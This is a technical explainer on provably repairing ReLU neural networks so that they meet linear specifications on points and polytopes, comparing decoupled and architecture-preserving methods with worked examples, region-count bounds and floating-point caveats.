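The constraint at 0.5 puts Δ₂ between −0.2 and 0.6, and the left-hand copy of 1 puts it between −0.6 and −0.2. The only value that satisfies both is Δ₂ = −0.2. There is no slack because the left piece is a line through the origin, so its output at 1 is always twice its output at 0.5, and the only way to fit both into the range is −0.4 and −0.8. With Δ₂ = −0.2, the other two constraints become

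- 0 ≤ Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0.4
- −0.1 ≤ 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0.3

Setting Δ₃ = Δ₄ = 0 satisfies both, so the smallest repair in the ℓ1 norm is the single change Δ₂ = −0.2. The repaired network outputs −0.8x for x from 0.5 to 1 and 0.2x − 1 for x from 1 to 1.5, so its output falls from −0.4 to −0.8 and then rises to −0.7.

Sotoudeh and Thakur give the same answer, but their printed constraints contain a mistake. They write −1 − Δ₂ for both copies of x = 1, omitting Δ₃ + Δ₄ from the right-hand one. The answer is still correct because Δ₃ and Δ₄ are both zero in it, but the missing terms matter in general. For example, Δ₂ = −0.2, Δ₃ = 1 and Δ₄ = −1.5 satisfy every printed constraint but make the right-hand piece 1.2x − 2.5, which is close to −1.3 just above x = 1.

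The extra copies never rule out a valid repair. As inputs approach 1 from above, their outputs approach the right-hand value at 1, so if all of those outputs satisfy A·N(x) ≤ b, the right-hand value does too. The copies are redundant when the repair changes only the output layer, because the Jacobian then contains only the values that enter that layer, and these come from the original network, which is continuous.

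The repaired network also needs a rule for inputs exactly on a boundary. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, and a repair might require the output to be at least 1 for x from −1 to 1. Raising both value biases by 1 satisfies every key point and gives |x| + 1 on both regions. At x = 0, however, both sums in the activation channel are zero. If the network treats a unit with a sum of zero as off, both value units output 0, so the network outputs 0 too. Using the activation pattern of either neighbouring region at such inputs fixes this, because the linear program has constrained both.

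### Finding the regions with SyReNN

The loops need a program that lists the linear regions inside a polytope. Sotoudeh and Thakur use their own tool, which they describe in a separate paper, *SyReNN* (2021). The tool starts with the whole polytope as one piece and goes through the network layer by layer. For each piece and each ReLU unit, it computes the unit's incoming sum at the piece's vertices. If all the sums have the same sign, the unit stays on or stays off across the piece. If some are positive and others negative, the tool splits the piece where the sum is zero. The network up to that layer is affine on the piece, so linear interpolation along an edge gives the exact point where the sum is zero.

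On the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, the sum into h₁ is negative at both ends and the sum into h₂ is positive at both. The sum into h₃ is −0.5 at one end and 0.5 at the other. It crosses zero halfway, so the tool splits the interval at x = 1.

SyReNN accepts only line segments and flat polygons, although these may lie in an input space with hundreds of dimensions. For example, it accepts the line segment from a clean image to a foggy copy of it. It stores a polygon as a list of vertices in counter-clockwise order, so consecutive vertices share an edge and a straight cut crosses exactly two edges. In three or more dimensions, the order of the vertices no longer determines the edges and faces, so the program has to store them separately. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried this and found the overhead too large. They also considered describing each piece by inequalities, but rounding errors in the inequalities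 build up from layer to layer, while rounding errors in a vertex list only shift a vertex slightly. SyReNN still uses floating-point numbers, so its regions are not exact unless they are checked in higher precision.

On eight planes through the input space of an ACAS Xu aircraft network, SyReNN found 30,769 to 38,965 regions per plane and took 10 to 13 seconds for each plane. In repairs of a digit classifier along 100 lines, the specification produced 16,024 key points. Each region a line crosses contributes two key points, one at each end of the segment inside it, so a line crossed about 80 regions on average. Listing the regions for all 100 lines took one second.

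### How many regions to expect

Each ReLU unit in a single hidden layer switches on or off across a hyperplane (a flat boundary, such as a line in a plane). A set of m hyperplanes divides a d-dimensional space into at most C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d) regions, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the m. For 100 units, the bound is 101 regions on a line, 5,051 on a plane and about 79 million in five dimensions. When d is at least m, the sum is 2ᵐ, one region for every possible on/off pattern. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) extends this classical result to deeper networks.

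The number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with depth, even on a line. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Feeding its output into another copy doubles the number of pieces, and each further copy doubles it again. Twenty copies in a row need 40 ReLU units and divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 2²⁰ pieces, more than a million.

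Such growth requires very special weights, according to *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019). With random weights, the expected number of regions along a line is proportional to the line's length times the number of neurons, regardless of depth. For more dimensions, Hanin and Rolnick's *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) bounds the average number of activation patterns at initialization by the number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) sharpens this estimate to order (Tm)ⁿ/n! for m neurons and n dimensions, where the constant T depends on the network's parameters. Sotoudeh and Thakur use mⁿ, where n is the dimension of the specified polytope, which may be far smaller than the input dimension.

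These are averages over random networks, while a repair concerns one trained network. But Hanin and Rolnick found in experiments that the bound also holds during training, even for networks trained to memorise data. The SyReNN counts are also close to the formula's estimate. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, so taking T = 1 gives 300²/2 = 45,000 regions on a plane. The match is partly luck, since the count also depends on the size of the plane. For all five input dimensions, the same formula gives 300⁵/120, or about 20 billion regions.

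This growth is why Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired only lines and planes. The aircraft rule they wanted to enforce covers a five-dimensional polytope, but they wrote that existing tools could handle only two dimensions for networks of that size. So they repaired ten randomly chosen planes through the polytope.

### Do newer enumeration methods lift the limit?

Several later algorithms work in more than two dimensions. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) lists some that start in one region and move through neighbouring regions until they have visited every one. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) gives another that handles connections that bypass a layer, but its comparisons use networks with only five hidden layers of four neurons each.

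The largest counts come from *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026), a Purdue University tool for proving that control systems are stable. Each region of one layer contains its own set of smaller regions from the next layer, and these sets don't overlap, so separate processors can explore them without coordinating. Within a set, the tool crosses one face at a time, uses a small linear program to check that the region on the other side has an interior, and then computes that region's faces and the vertices that polytope repair needs.

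Yarbrough and colleagues report that Hyperlyve took 8 seconds on a five-input ACAS Xu network, while the rival tools RPM and Relucent took 350 and 1,212 seconds. They ran the comparison themselves, on a 64-core processor. On an eight-input control network called Rejoin RL, Hyperlyve finished in under 16 minutes, while the other two tools hit the one-hour limit.

Once the regions are listed, the linear program still needs a constraint for every key point. Gaines and Bi (2026) prove in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that the average region in d dimensions has at most 2d faces, however large the network is. But a shape with few faces can have many vertices, as a d-dimensional box does with 2d faces and 2ᵈ vertices. If a typical region has about as many vertices as a box, Hyperlyve's counts imply the following numbers of key points.

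| Network | Input dimensions | Regions | Hyperlyve's time | Estimated key points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 2 | 280,217 | 78 s | 1.1 million |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 39,835 | 8 s | 1.3 million |
| Rejoin RL | 8 | 6,370,164 | 940 s | 1.6 billion |

The ACAS Xu estimate is less than ten times the roughly 150,000 key points that Sotoudeh and Thakur handled on their ten planes, so repairing such a five-dimensional box may now be feasible. Yarbrough and colleagues did not attempt any repairs, and their box was presumably small, since it contained only slightly more regions than one of SyReNN's planes. For Rejoin RL, the linear program would have billions of rows.

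Faster enumeration therefore relaxes the two-dimensional limit only for small networks and small boxes. Gaines and Bi still describe computing all the regions exactly as intractable for most networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the input dimension. Architecture-preserving repair avoids the enumeration by making the network affine over the whole specified polytope, so that only the polytope's vertices need constraints.

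## What does the guarantee cover, and what does a decoupled network give up?

Both repair algorithms either return a decoupled network or prove that no repair exists. In practice the solver can also run out of time, which leaves it unknown whether a repair exists. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried to make SqueezeNet classify 752 difficult photographs correctly by changing a single layer. Of the ten layers they tried, seven had a repair, two provably had none, and the solver timed out on the remaining one.

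### What a returned network is guaranteed to do

A returned network satisfies the inequalities at every input in the specification, and the proof covers no other input. The ten two-dimensional planes repaired in the aircraft test take up no volume in the five-dimensional region where the rule applies. Sotoudeh and Thakur collected 5,466 other inputs on which the original network broke the rule. The repaired network still broke it on 290 of them, so the rule doesn't hold throughout the region.

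The guarantee alone is easy to get for a finite list of inputs. Tao and colleagues built a lookup table that stores the right answers for the listed inputs and overrides the network on those inputs. For 100 foggy digits, the table took less than a second to set up and did not reduce accuracy on clean digits, but it did not improve accuracy on 9,000 other foggy digits. Researchers change weights instead because they hope the correction will carry over to similar inputs, but none of the theorems guarantees that it will.

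### The smallest change in weights can be a large change in behaviour

The algorithms minimise the size of Δ, the list of weight changes. In the running example, the smallest repair in the ℓ1 norm was Δ₂ = 0.6 and Δ₃ ≈ 1.133. For x above 1, this repair changes the output from a constant −1 to 0.533x − 1. The specification required a rise of only 0.8, at x = 1.5, but the output rises by 1.07 at x = 2 and by 5.33 at x = 10.

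Another repair sets Δ₂ = Δ₃ = 0.6 and Δ₄ = 0.8. It gives the same outputs as the smallest repair for inputs below 1 and a constant −0.2 for inputs above 1, so no output above 1 rises by more than the specification required. But its changes add up to 2 instead of 1.733, so the linear program does not return it.

In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) argue that weight changes can be a poor proxy for changes in behaviour. They would instead minimise the largest change in the output over the whole input domain. In one test, they used a decoupled network to enforce a rule about intruders approaching from the left, on a simplified aircraft network with three inputs. They then checked 79 linear regions in which the original network obeyed the mirror-image rule for intruders from the right. After they repaired 20 faulty regions, 8%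 of the 79 no longer obeyed the mirror-image rule, but all 79 obeyed it after they repaired all 87 faulty regions.

A user who cares about those 79 regions can add them to the specification, but a minimal repair can still damage behaviour that the specification leaves out. With 400 photographs to correct, repairing SqueezeNet's worst layer lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 51.4 percentage points, compared with 5.1 points for the best layer. Both repairs were provably minimal for their layer.

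### What "no repair" rules out

An answer of "no repair" holds only for the chosen layer and the original linear regions. Repairing another layer sometimes works. For instance, changing an output bias can move the output even where the chosen layer has no effect. But Tao and colleagues give an example in which no layer works.

Their network has one input, three hidden units and one output:

- h₁ = ReLU(−x)
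- h₂ = ReLU(x − 2)
- h₃ = ReLU(0.5x)
- y = 0.5h₁ − 0.5h₂ + h₃ − 0.5

Above x = 2, h₁ is off and the other two units are on, so the network's output is constant at y = −0.5(x − 2) + 0.5x − 0.5 = 0.5. The specification requires N(2.5) ≤ 0.4, N(3) ≥ 0.5 and N(3.5) ≤ 0.5.

All three inputs lie in one linear region, so the decoupled network stays affine across them after a repair. Its output at 3 is therefore the average of its outputs at 2.5 and 3.5, which is at most (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45, but the specification requires at least 0.5. Changing a different value layer, or all of them at once, doesn't help.

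An ordinary network can meet all three requirements if two biases in its first layer change. Changing the bias of h₂ from −2 to −3 makes h₂ switch on at 3 instead of 2. If the bias of h₃ also changes from 0 to −0.5, the output is 0.5x − 1 between 1 and 3 and stays at 0.5 after that. The outputs at the three inputs are then 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5. Tao and colleagues also find a repair, by using reference points that place the inputs in different regions. The patch networks that Fu and Li propose as an alternative to decoupling fail here because they add only one affine correction per region. According to Tao and colleagues, the patching tool doesn't detect the conflict and returns an incorrect network.

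Fu and Li list decoupled repair as incomplete, while Tao and colleagues call it complete for a single input and incomplete for several. The single-input claim is true if the user can choose to repair the output layer and that layer has biases, but it isn't true of every hidden layer.

This kind of conflict is probably rare for photographs. It requires several listed inputs to be in the same region and one of them to be a weighted combination of the others, which will almost never happen with a hundred images in a space of hundreds of dimensions. It is more likely when the input has only a few dimensions.

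### When either of two answers would do

The aircraft rule accepts either of two advisories, but Sotoudeh and Thakur had to require a specific one at each key point. They chose whichever of the two scored higher in the original network.

That choice can make the repair larger than necessary. Suppose three classes score 5, 4 and 6 at some input, and the rule forbids only the third. One weight raises the first score by 1 per unit of change, and another raises the second score by 10. The first class scores higher than the second, so the method requires the first class to score highest, which takes a change of 1 in the first weight. Making the second class score highest would take a change of 0.2 in the other weight.

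It can also produce a misleading "no repair" result. In the aircraft test, the proofs that every layer except the last was infeasible apply only to the stricter requirement, so a different set of choices might have allowed a repair in one of those layers. With k regions and two options in each, there are 2ᵏ sets of choices. A mixed-integer solver, which allows variables restricted to 0 or 1, could search through them, but the method would lose its polynomial-time guarantee.

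Part of the strictness is avoidable. To keep a forbidden advisory from winning, the chosen one has to beat only the forbidden ones, so the row that makes it beat the other acceptable advisory can be dropped. The vertex argument allows only one choice per region, but a region can be split in two where the two acceptable scores tie in the original network, and each piece can have its own choice. The scores are affine on the region, so the cut is flat, both pieces are polytopes, and the argument holds on each. Vertices on the cut get the constraints for both choices. This adds key points but requires no search.

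### A jump at the boundary

A unit in an ordinary ReLU network switches on where its incoming sum is zero, so its output starts from zero and the network stays continuous. In a decoupled network, a value unit's sum may be far from zero when its gate opens, so the network's output can jump. In the repaired running example, h₃ switches on at x = 1, where its value sum is 2.133 − 1 = 1.133, and the output jumps from −1.6 to −1.6 + 1.133 ≈ −0.467.

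Fu and Li object to decoupling for this reason and want a repaired network to remain continuous and piecewise-linear, as every ReLU network is. The jump matters most where a machine uses the output directly, such as for a steering angle, because a tiny measurement error near x = 1 can then change the command by more than 1. A function with a jump also has no Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the output can change, so robustness certificates based on that constant can't be used.

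Tao, Thakur and colleagues compare the two methods at length but don't answer this objection. There are some replies to it. Inside a specified polytope, the linear program constrains both sides of every boundary, so any jump there is from one permitted output to another. A classifier's answer also changes abruptly anyway where two scores cross. Fu and Li's patches avoid jumps by fading out over a strip, but the strip may have to be very narrow, so the output can still change very steeply.

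The objection also doesn't apply to every decoupled repair. With a smooth activation function such as tanh, the tangents and the output both vary continuously with the input. If the repair changes only an output layer without an activation function, no gates come after it, so the result is the ordinary network with new output weights and the second channel is unnecessary. The aircraft repair changed only such a layer.

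One could add continuity to the linear program as a constraint. The jump at x = 1 is Δ₃ + Δ₄, so the network is continuous there when the linear equation Δ₃ + Δ₄ = 0 holds. With this constraint, the smallest repair is Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ = 3.4 and Δ₄ = −3.4. Its ℓ1 norm is 7.4, more than four times the original 1.733. A larger network would need such equations along every boundary in the input space, including those far from the specification, and the linear program might then have no solution.

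### Real-number proofs and rounded arithmetic

The proofs treat weights and outputs as real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that rounding can make a verifier's results wrong. They developed a search for inputs that violate robustness claims about a pretrained network made by a verifier that ignored rounding. They also constructed networks that caused a second verifier to give wrong results.

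Their work is about verification, but repair has the same gap and is more exposed to it in one way. A smallest repair meets at least one of its limits exactly, since otherwise it could be made smaller. The running example meets two, −0.8 and −0.2. Its weight of 2.1333… has no finite decimal expansion, and rounding it to 2.133 gives −2.4 + 3.1995 − 1 = −0.2005 at x = 1.5, which is below the limit of −0.2. A computer keeps more digits, so its violations are far smaller, but they can still change a classifier's answer at an exact tie.

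The solver also adds error. All the linear-programming tools discussed here use Gurobi, which by default accepts solutions that violate constraints by up to about one millionth.

The result also depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice leaves 100, while adding the two 0.4s first gives 101. Two processors that add a layer's inputs in different orders can therefore give different outputs for the same weights. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses this to argue more broadly that verifiers considered sound give bounds for the full-precision model, when people need bounds for the network they deploy.

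A margin such as Refaeli and Katz's gap μ, which prevents ties, also absorbs rounding error if it is larger than the total error. After point repair, the user can then run the repaired network on every listed input, using the software and hardware that will run it, to see whether the repair holds on that setup. A polytope has too many inputs to check this way, so the user would need a bound on the rounding error over the whole polytope.

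Checking the network's actual code would be more direct. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examines software verifiers that do this and notes that they scale poorly to large networks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for robustness certificates.

Decoupling makes rounding more dangerous near a region boundary. If rounding puts an input on the wrong side of the boundary, an ordinary network's output hardly changes, because the linear formulas for the two sides agree there. A decoupled network's output can jump at the boundary, and the same mistake then makes it wrong by the full size of the jump. Inside a specified polytope, a margin still helps, because the linear program has constrained both formulas. But where several boundaries meet, rounding can produce a combination of gates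 that belongs to no region, and no constraint covers the resulting output.

### Storage, speed and tools

Fu and Li count a decoupled network as twice the size of the original. Tao and colleagues point out that only a naive implementation doubles the size, since the two channels differ in just one layer and the computer can store only that layer twice. For a digit classifier with 89,610 parameters, a second copy of the middle layer adds 10,100 parameters, or 11%. A second copy of the first layer, which takes 784 pixels as input, adds 78,500, or 88%.

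Running time also depends on which layer is repaired. Both channels compute the same numbers before that layer, so the computer can do that part once, but it has to run both channels from there on. Sotoudeh and Thakur call the overhead small. Using their own reimplementation, Tao and colleagues measured 0.35 seconds for 10,000 digits on a graphics processor, compared with 0.2 seconds for the original network. The 75% increase hardly matters for a network of this size, but it would matter for a large one that runs all day.

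Existing software may be a bigger obstacle. A value unit's gate depends on a sum other than its own. Software that can run arbitrary calculations can express this as a comparison followed by a multiplication, but software that accepts only a list of standard layers cannot. Verifiers written for ReLU networks have the same problem, because they rely on each unit's output depending on its own sum. The obstacle is more one of engineering than of mathematics, since the decoupled network has no more gates to search over than the original, and once they are fixed, the value channel is affine. Still, a user can't check a decoupled network against a further rule simply by passing it to an existing ReLU verifier. Tao and colleagues note that a network that keeps its original architecture works with such tools directly.

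Sotoudeh and Thakur left it to future work to turn a decoupled network back into an ordinary one that still meets the specification. Such a conversion can't always preserve the repaired function, because that function can have jumps and an ordinary ReLU network is always continuous.

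## How can a repair keep the original architecture?

The decoupled repair of the running example fails in an ordinary network, because h₃ switches on at x = 0.5. Tao and colleagues keep the ordinary network and forbid the switch. Here that takes one more linear inequality, which keeps the sum into h₃ at x = 0.5 from being positive:

0.5(1 + Δ₃) + (−1 + Δ₄) ≤ 0.

The solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm, 1.9, is the same repair found earlier for the ordinary network: Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ = 1.2 and Δ₄ = −0.1.

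### Turning an activation pattern into inequalities

In general, each specified input gets a reference point, which is an input whose activation pattern the specified input must have after the repair. It can be the specified input itself. If a unit is on at the reference point, the linear program requires its sum at the specified input to be at least 0, and the unit then outputs that sum. If the unit is off at the reference point, its sum must be at most 0, and the unit outputs 0. (Tao and colleagues write "less than 0", but linear programs can't express that, and at 0 both pieces of ReLU agree.)

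Confining every unit to one piece removes the need to search over cases. The sums and outputs are linear in the unknown parameters, so the sign constraints and the specification form a linear program. Every solution to this program satisfies the specification.

The linear program excludes some repairs that meet the specification. In the running example, when x = 0 is its own reference point, it excludes the repair that switches h₃ on to get an output of 0.5 at x = 0.

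When each input is its own reference point, the linear program is the decoupled program plus sign constraints. So if both methods may change the same parameters, every architecture-preserving point repair is also a decoupled repair, and the smallest decoupled repair is never larger than the smallest architecture-preserving one. The sign constraints also add rows to the program. For example, with 100 images and a digit classifier that has two hidden layers of 100 units, repairing the second hidden layer needs 900 rows for the classes and another 10,000 for the sign constraints.

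### Biases that can change along with the weights

Changing the weights of two layers produces products of unknowns, so earlier methods changed only one layer. But Tao and colleagues noticed that the biases of later layers can change too.

Layer k multiplies known inputs by unknown weights and adds unknown biases, so its sums are linear in the unknowns. Each unit then outputs either its sum or 0. Each later layer multiplies the linear expressions it receives by known weights and adds its own unknown biases, so the results stay linear. A linear program can therefore change the weights of layer k and the biases of layer k and all later layers. Biases before layer k have to stay fixed, because otherwise layer k would multiply unknown inputs by unknown weights, and its sums would no longer be linear.

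In the running example, this freedom more than offsets the sign constraint. If the output has a bias, initially 0, lowering it to −0.3 brings the output at x = 0.5 to −0.8 without changing h₂. The weight into h₃ then has to rise by only 0.733 to bring the output at x = 1.5 to −0.2, so the total change is 1.033 instead of 1.9.

Because the output biases are free, a repair also exists for any achievable requirement on a single input, whichever layer k the user chooses. When the input is its own reference point, the original weights already satisfy the sign constraints, so changing the output biases alone is enough. For instance, raising the output bias by 0.5 makes the output 0.5 at x = 0.

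None of this depends on keeping the original architecture. The later biases in a decoupled network's value channel also enter only by addition, so Sotoudeh and Thakur could have let the repair adjust them too. The newer method's better results may therefore be partly due to the extra biases.

### The point example in full

Tao and colleagues work through their method on the network from the three-point conflict. Write its hidden units as hᵢ = ReLU(wᵢx + bᵢ), with weights −1, 1 and 0.5 and biases 0, −2 and 0. The output is

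y = 0.5h₁ − 0.5h₂ + h₃ + c,

with c = −0.5. The specification requires an output between −0.1 and 0.1 at x = −1.5 and at x = −0.5, but the network outputs 0.25 and −0.25. The repair may change the weights into the hidden units and all the biases.

At both inputs, h₁ is on and the other two units are off. Using each input as its own reference point gives six sign constraints:

- at −1.5: −1.5w₁ + b₁ ≥ 0, −1.5w₂ + b₂ ≤ 0 and −1.5w₃ + b₃ ≤ 0
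- at −0.5: −0.5w₁ + b₁ ≥ 0, −0.5w₂ + b₂ ≤ 0 and −0.5w₃ + b₃ ≤ 0

Only h₁ contributes to the output, so the specification becomes

- −0.1 ≤ −0.75w₁ + 0.5b₁ + c ≤ 0.1
- −0.1 ≤ −0.25w₁ + 0.5b₁ + c ≤ 0.1

The repair that Tao and colleagues report changes w₁ from −1 to −0.4 and c from −0.5 to −0.2.

| Input | Sum into h₁ | Sum into h₂ | Sum into h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.6 | −3.5 | −0.75 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
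| −0.5 | 0.2 | −2.5 | −0.25 | 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 |

All six signs are right, and both outputs are exactly at their limits. The two outputs differ by −0.5w₁, which can be at most 0.2, so w₁ must rise to at least −0.4. At that value, 0.5b₁ + c must equal −0.2. Raising c by 0.3 achieves this with a smaller change than raising b₁ by 0.6, and the total change of 0.9 is the smallest possible in the ℓ1 norm.

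But the smaller change, to the output bias, raises the output at every input, so the flat stretch above x = 2 goes from 0.5 to 0.8. Raising b₁ instead would leave the output unchanged above x = 1.5. Tao and colleagues' objective penalises changes in the outputs as well as in the parameters, but only at the inputs in the specification, so it would not penalise the rise above x = 2.

### Why repairing the vertices isn't enough

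We can extend the first requirement to every x from −1.5 to −0.5 and add a second requirement that the output stay between 0 and 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 3. The original network violates the second requirement because its output rises from 0.25 at x = 1.5 to 0.5 at x = 2 and then stays at 0.5.

A point repair of the four endpoints sets w₁ = −0.4, w₃ = 0.366 and c = −0.2. At the endpoints 1.5 and 3, the outputs are then 0.35 and about 0.4, which are within the limits. But at x = 2, the output is 2 × 0.366 − 0.2 = 0.532. The network exceeds the limit of 0.4 almost everywhere between 1.64 and 3.

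The same repair is correct on the whole interval from −1.5 to −0.5. No unit switches there, so the output is a straight line between the endpoints. Between 1.5 and 3, the output bends at x = 2, where h₂ switches on. Tao and colleagues call a network locally linear on a polytope if it computes a single affine function there. For such a network, correct outputs at the vertices guarantee correct outputs throughout the polytope, by the averaging argument used for linear regions.

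Decoupled repair would split the interval at the bend and constrain both sides. Architecture-preserving repair moves the bend out of the interval.

### Flatten first, then repair

To make the network locally linear on a polytope, the repair must use the same reference point for every vertex. Here, the reference point can be −1.5 for the left interval, where h₁ is on, and 1.5 for the right interval, where h₃ is on. The four endpoints and three hidden units give twelve sign constraints. The original network violates only one, at x = 3, where the sum into h₂ is 1 but should not be positive.

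The first stage imposes only these sign constraints. Tao and colleagues' solution lowers w₂ from 1 to 0.75 and b₂ from −2 to −2.25, so h₂ switches on at x = 3 instead of x = 2. It also lowers w₃ from 0.5 to 1/3, which no sign constraint requires. Without this change, turning h₂ off at x = 3 would have raised the output there from 0.5 to 1.

The sum into a first-layer unit is affine in x, so if it has the right sign at both ends of an interval, it has the right sign in between. The network is therefore now locally linear on both intervals. In a deeper network, the same argument applies to each layer in turn. Once the first layer is locally linear on a polytope, the sums into the second layer are affine there too, so a sum that has the right sign at every vertex has the right sign everywhere inside.

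The second stage imposes the specification. In the example, it changes only the output layer. Let v₁ and v₃ be the weights from h₁ and h₃ to the output. At the four endpoints, the unit that is on has the values 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the constraints are

- −0.1 ≤ 1.5v₁ + c ≤ 0.1
- −0.1 ≤ 0.5v₁ + c ≤ 0.1
- 0 ≤ 0.5v₃ + c ≤ 0.4
- 0 ≤ v₃ + c ≤ 0.4

The solution v₁ = 0.2, v₃ = 0.6 and c = −0.2 gives outputs of 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The output is a straight line over each interval, so both requirements hold throughout.

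The two stages changed different layers, so this is no longer a single-layer repair, although each linear program still changes the weights of only one layer.

### The partition and the theorems

A deep network may need several flattening steps. The user specifies them in a network partition, a list of pairs (k, ℓ) with layers numbered from 0. The algorithm then works as follows.

1. Copy the network.
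2. For each pair (k, ℓ), solve a linear program that makes the layers before layer ℓ locally linear on every polytope. It may change the weights of layer k and the biases of layers k to ℓ − 1.
3. If any of these programs has no solution, return "no repair".
4. For one last chosen layer, solve a program that includes the specification at every vertex. It may change that layer's weights and the biases from that layer onward.

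The layer pairs in a partition may overlap but can't leave gaps, because each step has to start where the network is already locally linear. For a seven-layer aircraft network, Tao and colleagues used the partition (0, 3), (3, 4), (4, 5), (5, 6), followed by a final program for layer 6. The first program changed the weights of layer 0 and the biases of layers 0 to 2. The next three made layers 3, 4 and 5 locally linear one at a time, and the last imposed the specification on the output layer. For point repair the partition can be empty, because any network is trivially affine on a single point.

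The main theorem is that any network the algorithm returns satisfies the specification at every input in every specified polytope. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of vertices and the sizes of the network and the partition. It never lists linear regions, so it isn't limited to lines and planes, although a polytope in many dimensions can have a huge number of vertices.

No theorem guarantees that the overall change is minimal, or that no repair exists when the method returns "no repair". Each step settles its weights before the next one begins, so an earlier choice can make a later program fail. By contrast, when Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm returns "no repair", no change to the chosen value layer works.

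### Choosing the reference points

Even a single program can have no solution because of its reference points. In the three-point conflict, for example, h₂ is on at inputs 2.5, 3 and 3.5, so the program can't be solved if each input is its own reference point.

Tao and colleagues instead use 1.5, where h₂ is off, as the reference point for 2.5. The sign constraints on h₂ become

2.5w₂ + b₂ ≤ 0, 3w₂ + b₂ ≥ 0 and 3.5w₂ + b₂ ≥ 0.

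They put the bend between 2.5 and 3, and the program now has a solution. The reference point 1.5 isn't in the specification. It only supplies an activation pattern, so its own output doesn't matter.

The user chooses the reference points, and the algorithm's polynomial running time doesn't include that choice. With m hidden units, each input can have up to 2ᵐ patterns, so trying them all would require the exponential search that makes single-layer repair NP-hard.

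Polytopes add another source of conflict. For a first-layer unit, the sign constraints require a flat boundary that separates the polytopes where the unit should be on from those where it should be off, and such a boundary may not exist. If two neighbouring polytopes share a face, and the unit should be on at one's reference point and off at the other's, its sum must be 0 at every vertex of that face, so the unit has to switch exactly along it.

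### What flattening costs

Flattening can exclude repairs that meet the requirements. If the only requirement is the one on the interval from 1.5 to 3, lowering w₃ from 0.5 to 0.45 is enough to satisfy it. The output is then 0.175 at x = 1.5, 0.4 at x = 2 and 0.35 at x = 3. But the architecture-preserving program can't return this repair, because h₂ still switches on at 2.

With 3 as the reference point, h₂ has to be on across the whole interval. The smallest repair raises w₂ by 1/3, and the output falls from 0.25 to 0 along a straight line. With 1.5 as the reference point, h₂ has to be off, and the smallest total change is 2/3. Flattening therefore makes the repair about 7 or 13 times as large as the change of 0.05, depending on the reference point. (These totals allow changes to the first-layer weights and all biases in one program.)

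One drawback of using a single affine function throughout a region is that it can't approximate a curve. This may not matter if the network only has to give one class there, but it can matter for a controller, whose output is the command itself. Using one affine function on a polytope that contained one of SyReNN's ACAS Xu planes would replace more than 30,000 linear pieces with one.

Flattening also changes the network's output for inputs outside the polytopes. In the original example network, the contributions of h₂ and h₃ cancel above x = 2, which keeps the output at 0.5. The two-stage repair changes both units, so their contributions no longer cancel. Above x = 3 the output falls steadily, reaching −0.825 at x = 10.

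Smaller polytopes lessen the drawback but add constraints. A user can also cut a box into simplices, the higher-dimensional versions of triangles. In five dimensions, an affine function can take any values at the six vertices of a simplex, but not at the 32 vertices of a box, because its values at six suitable vertices determine the rest. In one of their aircraft tests, Tao and colleagues cut each box into 120 simplices.

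### Activation functions with curved parts

The method also works for an activation function that is linear only in places. One example is Hardswish, which some image classifiers for mobile phones use. If a unit's sum is z, Hardswish outputs 0 when z ≤ −3, z when z ≥ 3, and z(z + 3)/6 in between. Tao and colleagues require z at the specified input to be at least 3 if z at the reference point is at least 0, and at most −3 otherwise. Either constraint puts the unit on a linear piece, and the rest of the method works as it does for ReLU.

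With Hardswish, the sign constraints can force large changes even in point repair. A unit with a sum of 0.2 outputs about 0.11, but the constraint raises both its sum and its output to at least 3. The original network always satisfies the constraints with ReLU when each input is its own reference point, but with Hardswish any unit on the curved part of the function violates them, so the repair has to move it even if it has nothing to do with the error. This may help explain why accuracy on ordinary digits fell sharply in the Hardswish tests.

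They also repaired networks that use GELU, a smooth function common in language models. GELU approaches 0 or its input z far from the origin but is nowhere exactly linear, so the theorems don't cover it in exact arithmetic. Decoupled point repair handles both functions without moving any unit, because the value channel uses the tangent wherever the unit is.

### Patterns learned from data

Another way to choose an activation pattern is to look for one that correctly classified inputs share. *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) does this for one layer of an image classifier. It records which units in the layer are on or off for many training inputs, then uses decision trees to extract a pattern for each class, which may cover only some of the units. When the network misclassifies an input, the tool finds the units that differ from the correct class's pattern and changes some of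 their incoming weights until the units match it.

In their example, the second hidden layer has two units. For every input correctly assigned to class 0, the first unit is off and the second is on. The input (1.5, 2) also belongs to class 0, but the first unit is on and the network chooses class 1. That unit receives 2.5 and 2.75 through weights of 2 and −1.5. If the second weight changes by δ, turning the unit off requires

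2 × 2.5 + 2.75(−1.5 + δ) ≤ 0,

so δ must be at most about −0.318. They use −0.4, and the network then chooses class 0.

The constraint doesn't involve the network's output or its later layers, which keeps the problem small, but a matching pattern doesn't guarantee the right class. In the same example, the input (0.6, 1) already has the same pattern as a correctly classified input of class 1, yet the network assigns it to class 0. Usman and colleagues have to change an output weight to correct this.

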